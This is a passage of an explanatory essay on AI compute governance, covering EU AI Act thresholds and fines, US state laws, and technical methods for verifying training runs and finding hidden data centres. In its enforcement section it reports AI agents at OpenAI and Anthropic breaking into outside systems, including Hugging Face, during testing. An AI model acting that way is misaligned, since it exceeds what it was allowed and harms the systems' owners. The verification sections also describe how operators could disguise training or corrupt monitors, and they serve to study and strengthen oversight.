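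The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) assume that an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can perform up to 989 trillion operations per second and achieves about half that in practice. At this rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 23 days. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, at 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would fall below this threshold.

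The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure. A provider is roughly the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. It must notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total computation before the main training run begins. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking the computation it uses.

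After giving notice, the provider may continue training without asking permission. It must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack.

A provider can argue that its model is an exception, but it must show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, for instance with test results or forecasts. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason for exemption, since a dangerous model with good safeguards still needs supervision. It can also designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk if the model's abilities or impact are comparable to those of models above that threshold. The provider must then wait six months before requesting a reassessment.

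The Commission can move the threshold to keep up with technical progress. It takes "most advanced" to mean a level of ability that changes over time. This keeps the rules focused on the frontier, but one of today's most capable models could leave the class in a few years without becoming any safer.

### What counts as training computation

The Commission's general rule is that providers must count all computation that contributes to a model's abilities, including later training phases. They must also count the computation used to generate synthetic training text, including text they discard, unless the text is publicly accessible.

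This can decide which side of the line a model falls on. Imagine that the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model has it write 30 trillion tokens of new text, keeps the best 3 trillion and trains the model on them:

| Activity | Computation |
|---|---|
| Main training run | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Writing 30 trillion tokens | 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Training on the best 3 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
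| Total | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The model is now over the threshold. But if the developer published the text, the second row would apparently no longer count, and the total would fall to 7.6 × 10²⁴.

Providers do not have to count tests of the finished model, or experiments that informed their engineers but did not contribute directly to the model. In distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one, they can also leave out the computation used to train the larger model. One practical reason is that the developer of the smaller model may not know that figure. But a distilled model's total can then omit computation that produced some of its inherited abilities.

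Providers may choose their own estimation method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. A provider that honestly estimates 8 × 10²⁴ operations could therefore have used up to 1.04 × 10²⁵ and unknowingly exceeded the threshold. This matters little for the largest developers, whose models can exceed the threshold by a wide margin. A developer close to the threshold could choose assumptions that lower its estimate, although it must document them.

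The guidelines are not binding on providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the law.

### Models that another company modifies

If the original provider trains its model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new computation to the old. But another company that modifies the model becomes a provider itself only if the change is significant, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third as much computation as the original training.

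A company that modifies a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have to use more than 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third of the original compute, to meet this test. If the company cannot know or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the legal threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a company that meets the test when modifying such a model takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification.

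This spares the many businesses that make small adjustments to a model for their own use. But small adjustments can also be dangerous. Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests can take a tiny fraction of the original computation, far below the one-third threshold.

### The Commission's powers and its first requests

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, require safeguards, and restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

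The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the rules, in force since 10 August, for how providers must give the Commission access to a model and how the Commission may appoint independent experts.

The Commission has used only the first of these powers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers in the EU, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a law firm article published by Mondaq, gives 29 August. One set of requests concerned safety, security and outside testing. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. The compute threshold had some effect, since Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk had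 to answer extra questions.

The next round followed the summer's break-ins by AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Euronews reported that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, had found the two companies' voluntary documents insufficient and sent them formal requests (cited in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 6 November it asked both companies how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe (ECO, 2026, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*).

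The French technology site KultureGeek reports in *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) that replies to the Commission's requests arrived on 24 November and that the Commission had imposed no penalty. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Even if it opens a case in December, almost five months will have passed since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

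### Does the law cover a model still in testing?

The proceedings may depend on an exemption in the AI Act, whose definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think this puts the testing incidents outside the Commission's authority.

The Commission can reasonably answer that, under its guidelines, a model's life begins with the main training run and its provider must manage the risks from then on. A duty to notify before training ends would also make little sense if nothing before release mattered. Bloomberg's sources suggest the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. But this argument works best for models the company later sells. A developer that kept a very capable model for its own research and never put it on the EU market might escape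 the law altogether. If such a model helped to build the next one, supervision would start late.

### What a 3 per cent fine can deter

Take a company with $47 billion in annual revenue as an illustration. The maximum fine would be $1.41 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. A company that pays the fine but keeps what it gained from the violation loses the difference between the two. The earlier condition for deterrence then becomes

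p × r > gain from the violation / fine

The following gains are invented, and the delays are assumed to cost the company a tenth of its revenue while they last:

| What the company gains by violating its duties | Value | Required p × r |
|---|---|---|
| It skips tests and reports | $0.05 billion | 0.04 |
| It avoids a six-week delay | $0.54 billion | 0.38 |
| It avoids a six-month delay | $2.35 billion | More than 1 |

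The fine is large enough to make a company do its paperwork, and it may discourage a company from skipping a short delay. It is too small to enforce a six-month delay, even if the company were certain to be caught and fined, and it could be lower than the 3 per cent maximum.

Banning the model from the EU market would hurt the company more than a fine alone. If the company earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU and lost all of that for six months, it would lose $4.7 billion on top of the fine. The required product for the six-month delay would then fall to 0.38. But a ban would deprive European customers of a model they relied on, so the Commission would probably be less willing to impose a ban than a fine.

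The Commission's actual p and r are hard to estimate. ECO reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said Brussels had learned of some incidents from the press and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to the headline figure in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Responding is also politically difficult, because President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American firms, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to increase tension with Washington. The Commission can decide how far to go in each case, which helps it avoid excessive penalties but makes its response less predictable.

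### American thresholds at 10²⁶

The main American measures use a compute threshold ten times higher than the European one. The first was a reporting rule in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. States have since passed their own laws.

| Measure | Threshold | Main duties | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the federal government about training, security and safety test results | None specified in the order | Revoked on 20 January 2025 |
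| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, with further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

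A $1 million penalty is about 11 minutes of revenue for the company that takes in $47 billion a year. Penalties this small can hardly deter a violation that saves weeks, so the state laws rely more on publicity and on companies' wish to be seen obeying the law.

SB 53 reaches further into development than the European law in one respect. The law covers developers as soon as they start training a model above the threshold, and large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. It also makes a company's promises partly enforceable, because a large developer that violates its published framework can face a penalty. The developer may still weaken the framework or withdraw a pledge from it, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

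Other states have taken up the subject, including Illinois in SB 315. Utah's HB 286 would have applied the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million, and required incident reports within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without opposition, then died in the state Senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed".

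### Audits by law

Published frameworks and incident reports still leave outsiders dependent on what a company discloses, while an audit lets someone outside the company examine the evidence. Virkkunen describes testing by external experts as an obligation under the AI Act for very capable models. However, the European Commission acknowledged in its guidelines that outside evaluators were still developing their methods and might use inconsistent ones at first, and it plans to take this into account when enforcing the law. SB 53 requires developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators but does not require them to hire any.

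Congress is considering audits too. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan's revised version would require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement. Those requirements would cover a danger for which the amount of training computation is a poor measure.

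### Attempts to override the states

In the United States a federal law can override, or "pre-empt", state laws, but Congress has been reluctant to do this for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

The Trump administration has tried other means of curbing state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the administration's moves was a statute.

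Lawsuits can lead a state to change its AI law even without a court ruling. Colorado faced lawsuits from the Justice Department and from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and replaced its 2024 AI law before any court had ruled. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements.

The proposals in Congress to override state AI laws have become milder. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have blocked state laws for three years. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are central to the state laws. In November Trahan proposed turning this into a minimum standard that would leave stricter state laws in place,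 but Obernolte had not agreed. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which improves the chances of Trahan's version, but Trump could veto it.

Companies have a reasonable case for one national rule, since 50 sets of definitions and deadlines would be expensive to follow. But if Congress fixes that rule for years, it may lock in the wrong one. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote HB 286, told a panel in December that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

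### Harder to withdraw, but still a proxy

Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause by publishing a new policy, but no company can exempt itself from the AI Act that way. The Commission can adjust the 10²⁵ threshold, but the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block the change, and removing the duties altogether would require new legislation. The EU amended other parts of the Act in July 2026 and left the threshold unchanged.

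The legal form of a duty determines how hard it is to withdraw. The 2023 executive order lasted less than 15 months because a new president could revoke it with a signature. Colorado's law was passed by a legislature and still lost much of its content. A legislature that sees its own companies falling behind may also change its mind, much as Anthropic did, but it has to do so in public, usually after a debate where the law's supporters can object.

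In Schelling's terms, the AI Act ties a developer's hands because the developer cannot release itself from its obligations. The Commission has more discretion. It may investigate and impose a fine, but the Act does not require a specific penalty for a given breach by a set date. The law is still a substantial improvement because it moves enforcement decisions from the company to a regulator that does not lose revenue when a model is late, although the regulator has other reasons to hesitate.

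The regulator also starts with a figure that the developer supplies. Reporting a false figure is risky for a company whose employees know the true one, and the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers. But people can honestly disagree about estimates near the threshold, and technical checks on reported computation are still at an early stage.

Even an accurate count of training compute would miss some dangerous models, because distillation, better training methods and larger token budgets can make a model more capable without adding to that count. The Commission can designate such a model by name if it is below 10²⁵ FLOP, but it first has to detect the model's dangerous capabilities, as company testers do, and usually with less access to the model.

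## Checking a declared training run

A regulator or a rival government has only the developer's word for how much computation it used to train a model. Checking the figure directly would mean examining the model, the training data and the code, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets. Researchers have proposed several ways around this problem, and some published test results in 2026.

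### Fingerprints, transcripts and inspections

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out a protocol for dealing with an operator that would break the rules only if it could still appear to keep them. It has six steps:

1. Governments track AI chips from the factory to the buyer and keep a register of who owns each one.
2. At random moments, software built into each chip pauses it and copies the part of the model in its memory. The operator keeps the copy. The chip stores a hash, a short code computed from the copy that serves as its fingerprint, since no other file would give the same code.
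3. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, with the settings, the data in the order it was used, and saved versions of the model from along the way.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random from the register, look for signs of tampering and read the stored fingerprints.
5. For each fingerprint, the developer must supply a transcript that explains it. The two sides test the transcript on a "trusted cluster", a group of chips that both trust and that has no connection to the outside world.
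6. If the transcript passes, the inspectors use the same cluster to check whether the run obeyed the rules, for instance by adding up the computation.

The inspectors never see the model or the data, because the developer gives them only hashes and the raw files stay inside the trusted cluster. The copies have to be made at random times, or the operator could load a harmless model just before each one. Physical inspection is necessary because an operator with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security features, though doing so usually leaves damage that an inspector can find.

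### How many chips to inspect

Suppose that 1 per cent of a company's chips are working on a forbidden run. Each randomly chosen chip has a 99 per cent chance of being innocent, so the chance that a sample of n chips includes at least one guilty chip is

1 − 0.99^n

Inspecting 299 randomly chosen chips gives a 95 per cent chance of including at least one from a group that makes up 1 per cent of a company's chips. The size of the company hardly matters, as long as it has many more chips than the inspectors examine. If a company has 500,000 H100 chips, 1 per cent of them running at half their peak speed would reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 47 days. Reaching the American threshold of 10²⁶ in 90 days would take about 26,000 chips, or 5.2 per cent, and 57 inspections would then give the same 95 per cent chance.

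But finding a chip used in the forbidden run helps only if it has stored a fingerprint from that run. Frequent copying can slow training, because the chips work in step and all of them may have to wait while one is copied. Shavit assumes that each chip is copied every ten days on average. Over 30 days, a chip then has a 95 per cent chance of storing at least one fingerprint, and inspectors need to check 314 chips, compared with 299 if every chip used in the run had stored one. With one copy every hundred days, they need to check 1,155.

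A fingerprint from early in a run does not prove that the run exceeded the limit, because the developer could have stopped before reaching it. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit, although inspectors can compensate by setting their own target at half the limit. His standard calculation also gives inspectors up to 30 days after a run ends to detect it, by which time the developer could have copied the model. To catch a run before it finishes, inspectors would have to set their target at a smaller fraction of the limit and sample continuously.

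An operator gains little by using fewer chips for longer, since this gives inspectors more rounds of sampling. Spreading a run across several companies that each contribute a few chips helps it more, and inspectors would have to treat those companies as a single owner. Shavit estimated that catching a run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The number of inspectors needed would grow in proportion to the world's stock of chips.

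All these figures assume that every chip is on the register and that the software can distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Shavit had no reliable way to do this and accepted that some chips would have to be exempt at first. The figures also assume that the inspectors can recognise a false transcript. If a fake passes the tests for one chip, it will probably pass them for the others too, so inspecting more chips would not help.

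### Rerunning part of the training

An auditor could check a transcript by repeating the run, but that would take as much computing as the original. The result would also differ slightly, because computers round their results and the order of the calculations affects the rounding. For example, to four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 is 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, which brings the total to 1,001. A chip that does thousands of calculations at once may not do them in the same order each time. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a correct computation may therefore not match an auditor's rerun exactly.

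Shavit's answer is based on "proof of learning", which other researchers devised to show who had trained a model. The verifier picks two neighbouring saved versions of the model, repeats the training between them and checks whether the result is close enough to the later version. *SciCheck* (2026) takes a similar approach. The trainer publishes a plan before starting, and the verifier reruns short stretches of the training and judges whether the whole run looks like a genuine result of that plan.

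Suppose a transcript divides a run of 10²⁶ operations into 10,000 equal segments and the verifier reruns 100 of them at random, which takes 1 per cent of the original computation. If the developer falsified 3 per cent of the segments, the verifier has a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. But if the developer falsified only one segment, to hide the point where it switched to a different model, the chance is 1 per cent. "Proof-of-Learning: Definitions and Practice" proposed a rule for choosing which segments to check, but later researchers found ways to evade the paper's method.

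The problem is harder for arms control than for disputes over ownership. A thief who claims someone else's model doesn't know how the owner trained it, whereas a developer hiding a forbidden run knows the true history and can spend more on a fake history than on the run itself. One defence is to make the developer commit to its settings and data before it can know which fingerprints the chips will store. This defence does not transfer easily to reinforcement learning, in which the model produces much of its own data during training. OpenAI's largest planned run in the summer of 2026 was a reinforcement learning run, so the gap affects some of the runs governments would most want to check.

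Shavit left a secure test of transcripts as an open problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still listed detecting code and data designed to fool a partial rerun as an unsolved challenge.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues do not rely on a single protocol. They describe six "layers", each of which could in principle verify an agreement by itself if states developed it fully:

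| Layer | What it could show | What it relies on | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Which models, data and code the chip used | Chips without hidden weaknesses, though one side may not trust the supplier | Some features are common, but verification raises unsolved problems |
| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips fits the declared work | Devices that both sides have examined | Needs new devices and methods of analysis |
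| Power meters and other sensors, combined with reruns | Whether the declared work is genuine and accounts for the chips' total activity | Secure sensors and a trusted cluster | Small experiments and simulations |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Accomplices who are numerous or not fully loyal | Ready to use |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions in what people say | Accomplices who cannot lie convincingly | Simple, with precedents |
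| National intelligence | Any violation that spies can discover | Secret sources, which are hard to show to others | Already in use |

Several layers are useful because one may expose a violation that others miss. If all six were independent and each had a 40 per cent chance of exposing a violation, at least one would succeed 95 per cent of the time. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", but some share weaknesses. A small, loyal team could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews, and perhaps intelligence work too. A flaw in the trusted cluster could affect both kinds of external device. If the six layers amounted to only three independent ones, the chance of exposing a violation would fall to 78 per cent.

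The layers that depend on people are the only ones states could use soon. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the technical layers until research has advanced considerably. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It grades the technological readiness of periodic data centre inspections and whistleblowing as "high", and that of monitoring through special hardware as "low", the grade for measures without a working prototype.

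### Accounting for the chips' time

Inspectors who can confirm a declared run still need to know that the same chips did nothing else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called "compute accounting". A data centre records what its chips did, lets inspectors verify the record, and then shows that too little unexplained time remains for a violation.

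A data centre with 20,000 H100 chips has 1.8 million chip-days in 90 days. At half the chips' peak speed, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 234,000 chip-days, or 13 per cent of the total. To rule out an undeclared run of that size, inspectors must therefore account for at least 87 per cent of the chip-days. With 100,000 chips, the same run would take only 2.6 per cent of the total, so they would have to account for more than 97 per cent. Inspectors must also check that the declared jobs needed as much time as the operator says. If a job listed as ten days' work can finish in nine, the operator can use the chips for something else on the tenth day.

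Electricity use is an unreliable check on the total number of operations. Every operation uses energy, but the amount depends on the number format, the values in the calculation and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. The operator can do the declared work with as little energy as possible and use the energy it saves for hidden work.

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured how much hidden work on Nvidia's A100 chips power readings would fail to rule out. In the worst case, even a perfect power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. If the verifier could also rerun the declared work and observe the chips' operating conditions, the figure fell to as low as 5.9 per cent.

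If the same percentages held for the data centre with 20,000 H100s, the meter alone could miss up to 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, which is above the American threshold. In the most favourable case it could still miss about 9 × 10²⁴, just under the European one. Power measurements are therefore a weak check on the amount of computation unless inspectors can also rerun the declared work. Even the lower figure assumes that the declared work took place, which can't be confirmed from the meter readings.

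### Recognising training from its power use

Power measurements are more informative about the kind of work a chip is doing. In large training runs, the chips calculate together, then draw less power while they exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second. Chips that answer users' questions have no such regular cycle, because requests arrive at irregular times.

Four studies tested whether a computer program can recognise the difference. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used the sensors built into nine types of chip. These are convenient, but the operator might falsify their readings. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo, 2026) used a probe clamped around the power cables of a single H200, a newer Nvidia chip, to record 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 other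 kinds of work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a similar probe but recorded for hours. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter for a whole data centre.

| Study | Result without a known weakness in play | False alarms | Where it did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98% accuracy | Included in the accuracy | 43% detection for one disguise |
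| Gargiulo | 97% accuracy on unfamiliar models | Included in the accuracy | 48% to 88% for one disguise, but at least 98% with an additional test |
| Kimpson | At least 99.9% of five-second training samples | 0.6% of samples from declared text generation | Near 0% for one disguise after the operator corrupted the calibration |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes | 1% of five-minute samples | 13% of the best-disguised runs escaped for a whole day |

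Rahman, Tajdari and Gargiulo gave their programs labelled examples of training to learn from, while the program for the simulated data centre looks for the rhythm of training. In Kimpson's method, the verifier instead records the work that the operator has declared, and a program raises an alarm at anything that looks different. It detected all 188 periods of training that Kimpson had hidden among ordinary text generation, with a median delay of three seconds. But an alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which might be a harmless calculation.

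The weak point is the recording of the declared work. In one test, Kimpson added 18 samples of training (90 seconds in total) to the 340 samples that set the program's alarm level. The program then missed the best-hidden training completely, with no sign that anything was wrong. Testing it with undisguised training would not have exposed the problem, because the program still recognised training that wasn't hidden. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and test the program with disguised training.

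Monitoring each chip separately would also produce many false alarms. The program raised one in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip. At that rate, 20,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 2,300 an hour. This figure is rough, since it rests on a single alarm and Kimpson tested only a small model with three kinds of declared activity. A single meter for a whole data centre would raise far fewer false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues set their day-long test to raise a false alarm for about one in 1,000 innocent facilities. If inspectors ran a new test every day at 100 such facilities, they could expect about 37 false alarms a year.

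The most effective disguise in this simulation was to vary the amount of work in each training step, making the rhythm irregular. Even so, 87 per cent of the disguised runs were detected within a day, and in a small experiment the disguise required 93 per cent more computation to train an equally good model. In the earlier example of deterrence, where the probability of detection multiplied by the probability of response had to exceed 0.25, an enforcer with that detection rate would need to respond to only about 29 per cent of detected violations. But the power readings were simulated, and nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre. An operator could also install batteries to smooth out the rhythm, and the verifier would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips.

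### Limiting the network and adding hardware

Inspectors could make forbidden training impractical instead of watching for it. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Text needs only a few bytes per token, so a connection of one megabyte per second could carry about 250,000 tokens a second. Training across groups requires them to exchange corrections for every parameter. For a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, that is 140 gigabytes, and a single exchange over the same connection would take 39 hours. A group training alone would need about five years to reach 10²⁵ operations.

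This measure requires inspectors to have access to the building but not to the developer's code, and Scher and Thiergart think it would need only minor changes to existing technology. Its weakness is that developers are learning to train with less communication. If they compressed the corrections a hundredfold, the exchange would take 23 minutes, and they could also make the exchange less often. The limit would have to become stricter as these methods improved.

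A more ambitious proposal would build the checks into the hardware. In a "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", or FlexHEG, a secure processor sits beside the AI chip. It could store copies of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, or control which other chips the AI chip may connect to. An enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. Such a device could carry out much of Shavit's protocol without depending on the AI chip's own security. It might also fit chips already in use, many of which lack the features his protocol needs.

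Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that one version would take less than two years to design and test. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described the FlexHEG framework as still at an early stage of design. Each side would also have to be sure that the device gave the other no hidden access. A device that can restrict a chip can enforce limits as well as verify compliance, and Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such restriction.

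*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also warns that the line between training and using a model may become an unreliable boundary for regulation. Models now gain ability from longer processing after training, and training and use may come to look more alike to a monitor. Proof that a data centre did no training would then show less about how dangerous its models had become.

### A duty to declare large runs

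Daley applies these ideas to a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to announce in advance any training run on covered chips above a set amount of computation. Undeclared or unmonitored runs of that size would be illegal. Laboratories and data centre operators would keep records that are hard to falsify. A jointly run technical body would compare the records with lists of chips and could ask for access if it found a discrepancy.

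The agreement would give each side warning of what the other was doing, so that neither had to prepare for the worst. It would not cap AI development. Daley thinks such an agreement could appeal to both governments if they expect the competition to continue and doubt that a small lead would last. A country that expects its lead to bring lasting dominance would have little reason to join, since warning would help its rival catch up, and verification cannot give it an interest in restraint that it doesn't already have.

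Both sides would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what happens next. Daley wants monitoring during training, a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that increase in stages, from stricter inspections to losing access to the other country's market. This follows Schelling's advice to attach small penalties to small steps.

### Assurance and exposure

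Daley's main concern is a trade-off described by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who study why arms control is so rare. A state will accept an agreement only if it can see enough to judge whether its rival is complying. But that access can also expose the rival's weaknesses, which the inspecting state could exploit in a later crisis. The problem is worst when permitted and forbidden activities take place in the same building and observing it from outside is not enough to judge compliance.

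Large data centres fall somewhere between missile silos and fermenters in how difficult they are to monitor. A missile silo has one purpose and is visible from above, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspecting one may reveal valuable commercial secrets. Large data centres are easy to see once someone has identified them, but the same chips may serve a chatbot, a research laboratory and an intelligence agency. A monitor who checks how the chips are used could learn how quickly the country can mobilise them and where its bottlenecks are.

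New technology is often said to ease this trade-off by letting inspectors learn more from less access. Daley argues that it can also make agreement harder, because the programs that detect forbidden training can draw other conclusions from the same data. Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose that one country insists on at least a 55 per cent chance of detecting a violation, while the other will accept a loss of secrets worth no more than 6 units:

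| Access given to inspectors | Detection, current tools | Secrets lost, current tools | Detection, better tools | Secrets lost, better tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 30% | 1 | 50% | 2 |
| Number of chips and records of their use | 60% | 4 | 80% | 8 |
| Full details of the work | 90% | 12 | 95% | 20 |

With current tools, the countries can agree on the middle option. With better tools, that option exposes too much and counting chips still reveals too little, so no option is acceptable to both countries. The result depends on whether better tools increase what the middle option exposes faster than what chip counts reveal. If better tools raised the detection rate for chip counts alone to 60 per cent, the countries could agree on less access than before, as the optimists expect. Daley shows that better monitoring can leave the countries with fewer options they both accept,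 but not that it usually will.

The inspected country must also consider what its rival might learn from stored data with future tools. If it restricts access in response, the rival will be less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country can use this doubt to demand stricter inspections, which again increases the inspected country's fear of spying. The disputes over Soviet nuclear tests showed how long such an argument can last even when most of the evidence points to compliance.

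### Separating the answer from the secret

Daley's remedy is a requirement he calls filterability. A monitoring system should separate the fact inspectors need, such as whether a run stayed below the threshold, from everything else in the data. The inspected country should also be able to verify what the system collected, kept and passed on, so it does not have to trust the inspectors' promise to ignore the rest. Shavit's hashes and trusted cluster are an early attempt at filterability.

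The choice of instrument also affects how much a check reveals about a laboratory's work. Gargiulo's probe took 10 million readings a second, and earlier experiments by other researchers showed that physical signals from a chip can reveal the design of the model running on it. The simulated meter for a whole data centre needed only two readings a second to recognise training. It would probably reveal much less about any one model, although it could still show when a laboratory was busy.

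Even a system that gives only yes-or-no answers can leak information over time. If it reports every day whether a large run is under way, a rival learns when each run began and ended, and can combine this with satellite images, job advertisements and published research to estimate when the next model will appear. Daley therefore wants tests of what a system reveals over many questions and when its answers are combined with other sources. He cites research on "minimal disclosure" that measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks. This shows that designers can measure leakage, but not that a complete system would withstand a hostile government. No safeguard in the system can control what intelligence agencies work out from other sources.

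Daley recommends that laboratories, chip makers and government agencies begin joint tests before the two countries fix their negotiating positions, and that they produce results in much less than the two decades seismologists spent preparing for the nuclear test ban. Researchers in either country can do some of this work without a treaty. Kimpson has published his recordings, so they can already try to build a better detector or find a disguise that defeats his.

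## Finding undeclared data centres

Inspectors can check chips only if they know where the chips are. A state with a secret data centre could train a forbidden model there while inspectors confirmed that every declared site was obeying the rules. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates, though on thin evidence, that outsiders cannot expect to find a data centre smaller than about 10,000 H100-equivalents (roughly 10 megawatts).

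### Three tasks, one of which fails first

An agreement that limits training must cover every collection of chips large enough to exceed the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten divide this work into three tasks: keeping monitored chips compliant, tracking new chips from the factory to a monitored site, and finding existing undeclared chips. They consider how each task changes as the limit falls and smaller facilities can exceed it.

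Keeping monitored chips compliant costs more as the number of sites grows, but it doesn't get harder for any one chip. If the checks leave doubts, inspectors can cut the power to the whole site. Tracking new chips is feasible because so few companies make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. As a last resort, governments could halt production.

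Smaller undeclared data centres are harder to find because they give off weaker signals and resemble more of the buildings around them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding undeclared data centres is the first task to fail. They are confident about the other two tasks largely because of last-resort measures, which would be extremely expensive, and they don't analyse political and commercial obstacles.

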